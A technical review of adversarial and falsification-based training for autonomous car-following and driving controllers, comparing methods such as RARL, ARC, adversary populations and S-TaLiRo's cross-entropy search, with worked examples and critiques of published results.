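In an example with invented numbers, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 75 metres apart, when the leader starts to brake at 6 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² because its headway is 2.5 seconds.

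| Time (s) | Leader's speed (m/s) | Follower's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 31 | 74 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 24 | 32 | 71 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 33 | 66 | 2.0 |

After 1.5 seconds the headway is exactly on target, but the follower is 12 m/s faster than the leader. If the leader slows to 17 m/s and then holds that speed, the follower now has to brake at 1.9 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. If it had started to brake when the leader did, 0.95 m/s² would have been enough. A follower that brakes at only 1.5 m/s² from this point hits the leader at a speed difference of about 7 m/s. The same braking from the start would have kept the cars at least 33 metres apart.

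A car can brake about twice as hard as 1.9 m/s² even on the most slippery road in the simulator, so the acceleration alone does not cause the crash in this example. The follower must also be braking too gently once its headway has dropped below two seconds. That would fit the imitation policy's training, in which the lead vehicle never braked harder than 2 m/s² and the built-in driver had little reason to brake hard. The gentle braking is an inference, because Kuutti and colleagues identify only the acceleration as the flaw.

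The policy received the difference in speed as an input, so it could have learned to brake at a long headway when closing fast, but its two hours of examples probably contained few such moments.

The same reasoning suggests why the conventional test missed the problem. A follower that has settled at a headway of two seconds drops below its target soon after the leader brakes, so it brakes too. The flaw appears only if the leader first pulls away and then brakes while the follower is catching up. The test included only about 10 emergency manoeuvres in 10 hours, so that sequence may never have occurred.

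### Training method or training experience?

The two policies rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. The imitation policy kept a longer minimum headway than the reinforcement learning policy behind a conventional lead vehicle, but collided about 700 times as often behind an adversarial one. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning policy is significantly more robust to an adversary, and the evidence is strong for these two policies in CarMaker.

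The result is much weaker as evidence about the two training methods. Kuutti and colleagues tested one policy of each kind, and the reinforcement learning policy had driven about 100 times as long, with some 200 emergency manoeuvres and repeated practice on its own collisions. It also had a short-term memory of earlier states, which the imitation policy lacked. Any of these differences could account for much of the result.

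Other work points to a weakness in imitation itself. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) review earlier research and note that a small prediction error on recorded data does not guarantee good driving. *PerlAD* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, in a system that plans both steering and speed. Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning for speed control alone reduced the collision rate from 0.74 to 0.39 and raised the success rate from zero to 20 per cent. The reinforcement learning version was still far from safe, and the task was much broader than following a car in one lane.

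Giving the imitation policy the experience it lacked would be a more direct check, and the Surrey group later did this by fine-tuning the policy against adversaries.

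## How does training against a neural adversary work?

Kuutti and colleagues kept the follower's weights fixed while the lead car learned to cause collisions. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the two sides take turns learning, so the follower also practises on the situations that defeat it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for simulated robots, such as a walking figure and a pole balanced on a cart. They were concerned about differences between simulation and reality. If a simulator has the wrong friction or mass, the real robot moves as though extra forces were acting on it. They therefore trained a second neural network, which they call the adversary, to push the robot in the most harmful ways. They call the network that performs the task the protagonist.

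In the version that Wang and colleagues used for braking and cruise control, the adversary sets the lead vehicle's acceleration. Its actions represent another driver's behaviour rather than errors in the simulated physics.

### Two players and one reward

At each time step, both players observe the state and choose an action. The simulator applies both actions and returns a reward r to the protagonist and −r to the adversary. Such a game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let μ be the protagonist's policy, ν the adversary's policy, and R(μ, ν) the total reward that the protagonist collects on average. RARL looks for the protagonist with the best worst case:

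max over μ of [ min over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

The inner minimum is the protagonist's result against the most damaging adversary, and the outer maximum selects the protagonist with the best such result. Training on recorded traffic has no adversary, so it involves only the maximum.

The two objectives weight rare failures differently. Suppose that a BA policy fails in one traffic situation out of a thousand. Its average return is −0.001, so ordinary training can improve it very little. But over the worst 1 per cent of situations, the average is −0.1. Pinto and colleagues want to improve the average over the worst situations, and they use the adversary to find them.

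The adversary's strength determines how extreme those situations are. RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning when the adversary has no strength. If the adversary is too strong, the protagonist always fails and has no success to learn from. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the minimum starting gap limits the adversary's strength by leaving the follower room to stop, provided the lead vehicle cannot reverse.

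### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing its own policy alone. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the equilibrium reward R* of this game does not depend on which player commits first:

R* = max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of R(μ, ν)

A protagonist at equilibrium therefore earns an average reward of at least R* against every adversary under the same limits, including adversaries not used in training.

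For the BA task this would be a very strong guarantee. A follower that stops at once and stays stopped gets the best possible score, 0, so R* must be 0. Any equilibrium policy would therefore avoid collisions and reversing behind every permitted lead vehicle, though it might do so by stopping on the highway and staying there.

The guarantee is weaker for the ACC task because the reward depends on close following and slow driving as well as crashes. For instance, an equilibrium reward of −0.5 could mean no crashes but a lot of tailgating, or a crash in half of all runs.

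### Alternating updates

Pinto and colleagues do not try to compute the equilibrium, because the cost of the exact methods grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. RARL approximates it with a simple loop:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation, and update the protagonist. Do this a set number of times.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed and update the adversary in the same way.
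4. Go back to step 2.

While one network learns, the other is part of its environment, so any single-agent learning algorithm works. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, and Wang and colleagues used PPO.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of five robot tasks, using different random starts. In tests without an adversary, the RARL policies had a higher average score than ordinary ones on four tasks and about the same score on the fifth, balancing a pole. The advantage was smaller between the best policies of each kind. The best RARL policy scored clearly higher on two tasks (for example, 5,854 against 5,418 for the walking figure) and slightly lower on two others, so much of the benefit seems to have come from having fewer bad training runs. RARL policies also coped better when Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the friction after training.

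### One cycle for braking and cruise control

Wang and colleagues do not let the adversary interfere from the start, because the protagonist then learned more slowly. The protagonist first trains on recorded traffic for 200,000 steps, which is about 2.2 hours of simulated driving. After that, each cycle has two phases:

- **Ten protagonist updates.** The adversary drives the lead vehicle with fixed weights, and PPO trains the follower on the BA or ACC reward.
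- **One adversary update.** The follower's weights are now fixed. PPO changes the adversary's weights in the same way, but with the reward −r_BA or −r_ACC.

Wang and colleagues settled on ten follower updates for each adversary update by experiment, and repeated the cycle until both policies converged. This schedule gives the follower time to adapt to each version of the adversary, but it also gives the adversary only a tenth as many updates to discover new ways of causing a crash.

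Another problem in the BA task is that the adversary's reward is as sparse as the protagonist's, so the adversary learns only from runs in which the follower fails. If the follower fails in one run out of 200, about 90 per cent of 20-run batches contain no failures. All the rewards in such a batch are zero, so they provide almost no information for the update. The adversary therefore learns least when the follower is already good, which is when finding the remaining failures matters most. This is inferred from the reward; Wang and colleagues did not measure it. Kuutti and colleagues' adversary avoided this problem because its reward rose whenever the headway shrank, whether or not a crash followed.

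### Why the loop need not reach an equilibrium

Each update slightly improves one network against the current version of the other, but this doesn't guarantee that the two will converge. In an invented example, a small network can learn either of two car-following policies, and the lead vehicle can perform either of two manoeuvres. The table shows the collision rate for each combination.

| | Lead vehicle brakes at once | Lead vehicle pulls away, then brakes |
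|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 10% |
| Policy B | 10% | 0% |

Suppose that training has produced policy A. The adversary's best response is to make the lead vehicle pull away and then brake. The protagonist's best response to that is policy B. The adversary then does better by braking at once, so the protagonist returns to policy A. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and whenever training stops, there is a manoeuvre against which the final policy collides 10 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, the protagonist would choose A or B at random before each run, which limits the collision rate to 5 per cent whatever the adversary does.

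A larger network might learn to handle both manoeuvres. But PPO trains the follower only on the current adversary's behaviour, so once the adversary drops a manoeuvre, the follower no longer trains against it and may lose the ability to handle it.

Learning can also fail when one player is much stronger than the other. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller in systems that are hard to stabilise. Such an adversary can make training unstable and leave the policy less robust than before.

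Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in the linear-quadratic case, which is simple enough for proofs. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the two players' actions, and the cost is a sum of squares. They found that updating the players greedily in turn, as RARL does, "can easily destabilize the system".

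As a simplified example, suppose the system's state is a single number whose deviation from the target grows by 20 per cent per step without control. A controller that subtracts 40 per cent of the deviation at each step multiplies it by 0.8, so the deviation soon dies out. If an updated adversary adds back 30 per cent at each step, the factor becomes 1.1, and after 50 steps the deviation is about 117 times as large as at the start. The controller then has to learn from an unstable system.

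Zhang, Hu and Başar propose other algorithms for the linear-quadratic case. One uses two nested update loops and keeps the controller stable against the adversary throughout training. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, the stability guarantees apply to the proposed method but not to the original alternating scheme. A reviewer also noted that dynamics are rarely linear everywhere in practice.

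Wang and colleagues' point-mass cars are closer to this setting than most systems, because their positions and speeds respond linearly to acceleration. But the BA and ACC rewards are not sums of squares, and a neural network is not a linear controller, so neither the guarantee nor the instability necessarily carries over. Wang and colleagues' RARL policies still collided in some test scenarios, which suggests that training did not reach the BA equilibrium.

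### Paying the adversary to hold back

A zero-sum adversary's reward gives it little incentive to limit its disturbances. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that the adversary's best choice was almost always the largest disturbance permitted. Some of the controllers trained against it became too cautious, and others never recovered from early failures. Because the adversary was predictable, the controllers also overfitted to it and did badly against other disturbances.

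Their remedy is a semi-competitive game where the adversary's reward is −r plus a bonus for moderation. At each step, it gets 3 points if its disturbance to the acceleration stays below the maximum, and another 3 if its disturbance to the steering does. The idea is that a weak protagonist fails even under gentle disturbances, so the adversary can collect the bonus as well. As the protagonist improves, the adversary needs stronger disturbances to make it fail. The bonus is crude, though, because it is the same for a disturbance at 1 per cent of the maximum as for one at 99 per cent.

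Ma and colleagues combined this change with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a training method that addresses the cycling problem. Each player has two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent, and the other learns the average of the player's own past behaviour from a stored sample. The best-response network trains against the opponent's average behaviour rather than its latest behaviour. In the invented example above, the follower would face a mixture of both manoeuvres, so it could not forget how to respond to either.

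A single car on a straight, three-lane road had to keep its lane or move to another within 10 seconds. The road was empty, so the task did not involve car following, and a "collision" meant leaving the road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values. Ma and colleagues trained five policies, one without an adversary and one for each combination of method and game, and ran each for 500 episodes per test.

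| Test | Semi-competitive NFSP | The other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances, often extreme | No failures | The policy trained without an adversary was nearly as safe, but its reward fell faster |
| A new adversary trained against the finished policy | No failures | The policy trained without an adversary started with none, then got worse quickly |
| Steering that responds more slowly than in training | Safer than without an adversary, at slightly lower reward | Many of the adversarial policies were less safe than the one trained without an adversary |
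| Different distances between the axles | Safer than without an adversary, at slightly lower reward | Many of the adversarial policies brought no improvement |

Ma and colleagues give the remaining failure rates only as plots. Zero failures in 500 episodes is a good result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

The poor results for plain RARL should be interpreted with some caution, because Ma and colleagues matched the methods on training time but not on the amount of driving they learned from. The batch sizes and update counts they report imply that the protagonist without an adversary learned from about five times as much driving as the RARL protagonist after their training began to differ. They also seem to have trained only one policy of each kind, so chance may have affected the results. Still, the results show that adding an adversary does not guarantee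 a safer car.

### Low reward or real danger?

Another objection to the zero-sum game is that a low reward need not mean danger. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own RARL policies, and the ACC reward shows how it could happen. Suppose the follower has stopped behind the lead vehicle, which then drives off. If the follower stands still for one second longer, it loses 0.05 at each of 25 steps, or 1.25 in total. The adversary gains more from this hesitation than from a crash, which would give it 1. Under the BA reward, however, the adversary gains only from collisions and reversing, so the objection does not explain why RARL left failures in that task.

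Two recent methods replace the zero-sum game with a general-sum one, in which the adversary has a separate reward, earned only through safety failures such as collisions. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents IGCARL, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called CARRL. Both adversaries corrupt what the controller observes rather than driving a lead car. The task is an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic at a simulated junction. The controller observes the car's own motion and the six nearest vehicles, and sets only the car's acceleration.

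The adversary first selects a target acceleration for the car. A second program then searches for a small change to the observations that moves the controller's output towards that target, changing no number by more than a limit ε. IGCARL's adversary can attack at every step, but CARRL's can attack at no more than 5 of up to 30 steps, so it has to learn when an attack does the most damage.

Both methods also change how the controller learns. IGCARL penalises the controller for actions that are risky under correct observations and for responding very differently to correct and corrupted observations. CARRL has a similar consistency rule and draws half of each training batch from the few steps that the adversary attacked.

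| Method | Limit ε | Collision rate | Lowest rate among the compared methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | 0.01 | 4.00% | 0.60% |
| IGCARL | 0.03 | 25.50% | 42.75% |
| IGCARL | 0.05 | 12.83% | 31.83% |
| CARRL | 0.03 | 3.67% | 31.83% |
| CARRL | 0.05 | 4.40% | 50.50% |
| CARRL | 0.07 | 38.67% | 61.33% |

Fan and colleagues report a success rate at least 27.9 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. This is a relative increase, from 68.17 to 87.17 per cent at ε = 0.05, or 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL was slightly worse than several older methods. IGCARL crashed less often at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the larger limit permits every attack that the smaller one does. If the controllers were the same in both tests, the adversary at 0.05 must have missed some effective attacks.

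CARRL's improvement of "at least 22.66%" is in percentage points and holds at all three limits. Some of it may come from slower driving, since the CARRL car averaged 10.98 m/s without attacks, compared with 12.97 m/s for a controller trained with PPO. In Wei and colleagues' test with attacks at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than a variant trained against such attacks. It also completed fewer turns, so more of its runs must have ended with the car neither crashing nor reaching its lane.

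These results are weak evidence about the effect of the general-sum objective itself. Fan and colleagues describe DARRL, the strongest earlier method in IGCARL's comparison, as already using an adversary that tries to maximise collisions. IGCARL differs from DARRL in planning attacks over several steps and in its training constraints, and either could explain the gain. Neither paper directly compares the objectives by testing its own method with a zero-sum adversary in place of the new one. The argument for aiming at collisions is plausible for any controller with a mixed reward, including the ACC policy, but there is still no evidence for it in car following.

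## Does a controller trained against one adversary withstand new ones?

A controller trained against one adversary practises only against the manoeuvres that adversary has learned, whatever the adversary's reward. If the same adversary drives the lead vehicle in the final test, a good result may show only that the controller has learned to handle that adversary. A harder test is to freeze the controller's weights and train new adversaries against it.

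Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested this in a game where one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. They trained a blocker that won 87 per cent of games against the original runner. After they fine-tuned the runner against this blocker, the blocker won only about 10 per cent. But new blockers trained against the fine-tuned runner won at least as often as the first one had originally. The first blocker had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones tripped it by lying on the ground.

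The fine-tuned runner had also lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. When Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned a runner against the adversary and a normal opponent together, it kept more of that ability, but the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

Even programs that far outperform humans can remain vulnerable to new adversaries. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for superhuman programs that play the board game Go, including adversarial training repeated over several rounds. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the original one, so the defences had not generalised even within a single family of attacks.

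### Excessive caution

A controller can also avoid collisions by driving slowly or staying far behind other cars, but this makes it less useful. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares driving policies on the same set of adversarial scenarios. The policies steer and accelerate through simulated traffic rebuilt from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo.

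| Training | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 44% | 62% | 8.77 |
| Attacks from a rule-based generator | 33% | 50% | 5.99 |
| Attacks from CAT, which picks trajectories likely to cause a collision | 37% | 58% | 6.85 |
| Attacks from SAGE, the paper's own generator | 31% | 69% | 8.98 |

Training on rule-based attacks cut collisions by a quarter, but the policy drove about a third more slowly and covered less of its route. SAGE makes the attacks stronger and more frequent during training, and its policy was safer without slowing down. SAGE also generated the test scenarios, which gave its policy an advantage. Even so, the policy's speed suggests that adversarial training doesn't have to make a controller more cautious.

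Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, attribute excessive caution to training on scenarios that no driver could survive. If a crash is certain, every action receives the same heavy penalty, so the policy becomes timid without learning which actions are better. They retrained a scenario generator to favour attacks that a rule-based expert could survive, which reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 (about 4 per cent) to 20. A policy trained on the new attacks crashed in 14.8 per cent of normal scenarios and completed 78 per cent of its route, compared with 16.0 per cent and 76 per cent for one trained on the old attacks.

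The crash rates differ in the direction that fits the explanation, but by less than they vary between training runs. Training on the old attacks also didn't make the policy timid in this experiment, since it completed slightly more of its route than a policy trained without attacks. The evidence that solvable scenarios help is therefore better than the evidence that unsolvable ones cause caution.

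### One loss for two networks

Kuutti and colleagues designed Adversarially Robust Control (ARC) to avoid both problems in car following. They started from the imitation policy that had accelerated towards braking cars in their earlier tests. This policy is a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. It takes the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the headway, and outputs one number between −1 (full brake) and 1 (full throttle).

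ARC has no reward for the follower. Both networks learn from the adversary's loss, which is the quantity that the adversary's own training reduces:

L = −log π_A(a)·Â − β·H

Here π_A(a) is the probability density that the adversary gives to the acceleration it chose, and Â is the advantage of that choice. H measures how random the adversary's choices are, and its weight β is only 0.0001. Suppose the lead vehicle braked, with a density of 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Ignoring the last term, the loss is −log(0.5)·2, or about 1.4. If the adversary becomes more likely to brake and the density rises to 0.8, the loss drops to about 0.4. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the loss and the follower's weights to raise it.

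The adversary receives the follower's pedal command as an input, so the loss depends on the follower's weights. The training program can calculate how a small change in those weights would alter the loss, and no one has to write a reward or supply correct actions. The method can therefore be applied to a policy trained in almost any way, provided that its weights are accessible.

The weakness of this signal is that it has no term for keeping up with traffic. The adversary's reward falls as the headway grows, so the follower can reduce it by dropping back.

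Kuutti and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original policy. At each step, they compare the follower's pedal command a_P with the command a_IL that the original imitation policy would have given in the same state. The follower then minimises

−L + λ·|a_P − a_IL|

with λ set to 50,000. They call the second term a distillation loss, after a technique for training one network to reproduce another's outputs.

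The last part of ARC addresses overfitting to one adversary. The follower trains in n simulations in parallel, each with its own adversary driving the lead vehicle. Each simulation copies the follower's current weights, computes an update from its own driving and sends it back to the shared follower. The adversaries exchange nothing, so they can learn different manoeuvres.

Before this joint training, Kuutti and colleagues trained five adversaries against the original policy for 2,500 episodes. The joint training lasted another 2,500 episodes in total, whatever the value of n. They replaced the full CarMaker simulator with a neural network that imitates it, which can make training up to 20 times as fast.

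### Collisions against newly trained adversaries

After fine-tuning, Kuutti and colleagues froze each policy and trained five new adversaries against it, for 2,500 episodes each. They also tested every policy in CarMaker behind a lead vehicle that performed ordinary highway manoeuvres at 17 to 40 m/s and braked at up to 6 m/s². In the table, "fixed" means that the one training adversary's weights did not change during fine-tuning. In rows with a value of n, the adversaries kept learning and the penalty applied.

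| Policy | Collisions in 2,500 episodes, new adversaries | Episodes to first collision | Collisions, ordinary driving | Mean headway, ordinary driving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 800 | 245 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Fixed adversary, no penalty | 0 | none found | 0 | 21.08 |
| Fixed adversary, with penalty | 2,490 | 3 | 55 | 3.30 |
| n = 1 | 1,150 | 16 | 0 | 2.02 |
| n = 5 | 456 | 538 | 0 | 1.99 |
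| n = 10 | 224 | 532 | 0 | 1.99 |
| n = 25 | 78 | 1,146 | 0 | 1.99 |
| n = 50 | 320 | 775 | 0 | 1.99 |

The policy with no collisions is the least useful. It drove 585 metres behind the lead vehicle on average and never came closer than 50 metres in the ordinary test. Mei and colleagues' explanation fits this case poorly, because the limits on the lead vehicle are meant to ensure that collisions can be avoided. A simpler explanation is that training gave the policy no incentive to keep up.

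Adding the penalty while keeping the adversary fixed produced by far the worst controller. New adversaries needed three episodes on average to cause a collision and then succeeded almost every time. The policy also crashed 55 times in ordinary driving, where the original policy had not crashed at all, so the penalty did not prevent forgetting. This may be because the penalty applies only in states the follower meets during fine-tuning. A lead vehicle that repeats one manoeuvre produces a narrow range of states, and the penalty does not preserve the follower's old behaviour outside that range.

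Letting the single adversary learn (n = 1) more than halved the collisions and restored performance in ordinary driving. But the policy still collided 44 per cent more often than it had before any adversarial training, and its first collision came after 16 episodes instead of 245. On this evidence, training against one learning adversary can make a follower easier to defeat. The RARL policies of Wang and colleagues were also trained against one learning adversary, although they differed from ARC in almost every other respect.

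The policy improved on the original only with several adversaries. The reduction that Kuutti and colleagues report comes from the row for n = 25:

(800 − 78) / 800 = 0.9025, or 90.25 per cent

Part of this reduction arises because the adversaries took longer to cause a first collision with the n = 25 policy. Counting only the episodes after the first collision roughly corrects for this. The original policy collided in 800 of its remaining 2,255 episodes (35 per cent) and the n = 25 policy in 78 of 1,354 (6 per cent), so most of the improvement remains.

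The new adversaries were similar to those used in training. They had the same learning algorithm, reward and speed limits, and the same inputs except for the follower's pedal command, which they could not observe. A different search method might find more collisions.

The ablation also leaves the penalty's role unclear. Kuutti and colleagues removed it only for the fixed adversary, so the table does not show whether a follower trained against 25 learning adversaries needs it. The penalty could even do some harm, because it also applies in dangerous states, where the original policy is a poor guide, and so encourages the follower to accelerate towards a braking car. Setting λ to zero, or to a few smaller values, with n = 25 would answer both questions.

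### Why 50 adversaries did worse than 25

Collisions fell steadily up to n = 25, then rose from 78 to 320 at n = 50. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that the cause is the fixed total of 2,500 training episodes. Doubling the simulations from 25 to 50 cuts the follower's episodes with each adversary from about 100 to about 50, which may be too few for it to learn how to counter them.

The training curve for n = 25 gives this some support. The adversaries' average reward rose during the first 1,000 episodes. The follower then gained the advantage, and the reward settled near 0.5, which corresponds to a headway of two seconds. If the curve counts episodes across all simulations, each adversary had driven about 40 episodes before the follower gained the advantage. At n = 50, each adversary drives only 50 episodes in all of training.

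A direct test would train with 50 adversaries for 5,000 episodes, which restores 100 episodes per adversary. This also doubles the follower's own experience, so the n = 25 policy would need 5,000 episodes too. If the explanation is right, the longer run should reduce the n = 50 policy's collisions to 78 or fewer. If they stay near 320, another cause is more likely, such as stale updates. With 50 simulations running at once, many compute an update for follower weights that the others have already changed.

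The rise could also be due to chance. Each average covers five adversaries, apparently all trained against the same fine-tuned policy. The results therefore measure how much adversaries vary, but not how much the follower would vary if Kuutti and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning several policies for each value of n would show whether the rise is real.

### Populations of adversaries in simulated robots

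*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) provides independent evidence for using several adversaries. It illustrates the weakness of training against just one with the example of a robot that walks east in a side wind. If the only adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. With several adversaries, any habit that defeats one leaves the robot vulnerable to another, so it has to prepare for wind from both sides.

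Vinitsky and colleagues trained controllers against populations of adversaries that disturb a robot's motor commands. Each episode used one adversary picked at random, and PPO updated the controller and every adversary from the episodes in which they took part. For each population size, the team trained ten policies and then tested each policy against adversaries from the other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against the others. Policies trained against three held up against nearly all the adversaries from other runs.

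This swap is a milder test than the one for ARC, because the unfamiliar adversaries had learned to defeat other policies and did not adapt to the one being tested. The single-adversary policies still failed it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the groups of three might have been weaker, so they also tested every policy on robots with changed friction and mass. The table gives the average reward in tests they had not used for tuning.

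| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population of adversaries made a large difference for the hopper, a modest one for the cheetah and hardly any for the ant. A simpler method, which varied friction and mass at random during training, did better than any population on the hopper and the ant but much worse on the cheetah. This method had an advantage because its training included the same kinds of change as the tests.

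Vinitsky and colleagues trained the hopper against populations of up to 11 adversaries, keeping the total amount of training constant. The test score rose until there were three adversaries and mostly declined after that. They had predicted this for a reason similar to Kuutti and colleagues', that each adversary gets less practice as the population grows, so the controller trains against half-trained opponents, but they say they have not proved it. Two unrelated systems show the same rise and fall under a fixed training budget, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the ARC result. The best number of adversaries was three for the hopper and 25 for the follower, so neither figure is a useful rule for other tasks.

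### Tests that reuse the training opponent

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler procedure on a simulated multi-lane highway, where a policy chooses when to change lane, speed up or slow down:

1. PPO trains the ego vehicle among rule-based traffic.
2. A second algorithm, TD3, trains adversarial vehicles against that policy. An adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both do, and −1 if it crashes alone.
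3. PPO trains a new, "robust" policy among the adversaries from step 2.

The adversaries do not change in step 3, and no penalty keeps the new policy close to ordinary driving. The design therefore resembles the ARC variants with a fixed adversary, which either fell far behind or failed almost every time. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the robust policy in 100 runs among their adversarial vehicles, on a road with three lanes instead of the four used in training. It earned more reward and lasted longer than the policy from step 1.

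The study did not train any new adversaries against the robust policy, and it reports no collision counts. The reward also includes speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, so a higher total does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, although the longer runs suggest there were fewer. A follower that had overfitted to its training adversary could pass this test, so the result does not show how the robust policy would perform against other adversaries.

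Testing a controller on scenarios from another generator falls between reusing the training adversary and training a new one. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation* compares its four policies in this way.

| Training | Collision rate, CAT scenarios | Collision rate, rule-based scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based generator | 34.8% | 29.3% |
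| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% |

The CAT and rule-based policies each did best on the attacks they had trained on, as one would expect from overfitting. But both crashed less on unfamiliar attacks than the policy without adversarial training, so a large part of what they had learned carried over. Differences of a few points mean little, because results varied by three to five points between runs.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a larger comparison, found even less overfitting. It averaged results over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each. Compared with training on recorded traffic alone, training on CAT attacks reduced the crash rate by 15 per cent on CAT scenarios and by 9 to 16 per cent on scenarios from three other generators. The paper's own method, ADV-0, updates its generator as the driving policy improves, but this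 lowered the average crash rate across five test environments only from 25.8 to 24.0 per cent. ARC gained far more from letting its single adversary learn.

The variety of the attacks may explain the gap. CAT and ADV-0 alter the motion of vehicles in many different recorded scenes, so even a generator that never learns exposes the policy to a wide range of situations. In ARC, one small network controls one car in a single lane, and a follower can adapt to the manoeuvre the network uses most without learning much about any other.

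## How does falsification find failing scenarios and feed them into training?

In falsification-based RARL (FRARL), Wang and colleagues replace the neural adversary, which drives the lead vehicle step by step and can react to the follower, with a falsification program. The program fixes the whole scenario in advance: where the lead vehicle starts, how fast it is moving and how it accelerates over the next 20 seconds. It then runs the simulation and checks whether the follower breaks the safety rule. If the follower doesn't, the program tries other scenarios, guided by how close the earlier ones came to a violation. Wang and colleagues train the follower on the failures the program finds.

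### Searching for the lowest robustness value

Falsification treats the policy and the simulator as a single system. The input to this system is a scenario, which has two parts in the braking and cruise-control tasks:

- x₀, the lead vehicle's starting position and speed
- u, the lead vehicle's acceleration at each moment of the run

The output is the resulting motion of both cars. The program needs only the ability to run the system. It uses neither the policy's weights nor the equations that move the cars, so researchers call the system a black box. The task is then to

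minimise ε(x₀, u) over all permitted x₀ and u

where ε is the robustness value of the rule against collisions and reversing. Any scenario with a negative value is a counterexample. The search can stop at the first one and does not have to reach the true minimum.

Wang and colleagues switch off the policy's randomness during the search, as they do in the tests. The same scenario then always produces the same run, so the program can reproduce any failure it finds.

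Falsification tools build the lead vehicle's acceleration signal from a few numbers. A 20-second signal in the simulator consists of 500 values, and choosing each one independently would be a poor way to search because most of the accelerations would cancel out. If they were random with a standard deviation of 3 m/s², the lead vehicle's speed would typically change by less than 3 m/s over the whole run.

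*S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, presents the MATLAB toolbox that Wang and colleagues later used. In its demonstration, the input signal is a smooth curve joining four evenly spaced control points. This makes the search much easier but restricts what it can find. Over 20 seconds, the points would be almost seven seconds apart, so the signal could not include a one-second jab at the brakes. Wang and colleagues do not report how many numbers define their acceleration signals.

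The S-TaLiRo toolbox runs a loop in which a sampler proposes a scenario, a simulator runs it, and an analyser computes the robustness value, which the sampler uses to choose the next scenario. If time runs out before it finds a violation, it returns the scenario with the lowest value so far. In the demonstration, on a heating system for ten rooms that each have a minimum permitted temperature, S-TaLiRo found starting temperatures and an input signal that let a room fall below its minimum, with a robustness value of −0.429.

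The simplest sampler ignores robustness values and picks scenarios at random with equal probability. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) reports that experiments on complex system models found violations more consistently when robustness guided the search.

### The cross-entropy method

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, introduced the sampler that Wang and colleagues chose. It found violations faster and more consistently than the other S-TaLiRo methods in their comparison. The method learns which kinds of scenario are dangerous by adjusting a probability distribution over scenarios:

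1. **Sample.** Draw a number of scenarios from the current distribution.
2. **Rank.** Simulate each one, compute its robustness value and sort the scenarios by that value.
3. **Keep.** Retain the few scenarios with the lowest values and discard the rest.
4. **Refit.** Change the distribution so that scenarios like the retained ones become more probable.
5. **Repeat.** Return to step 1 with the new distribution, until it settles.

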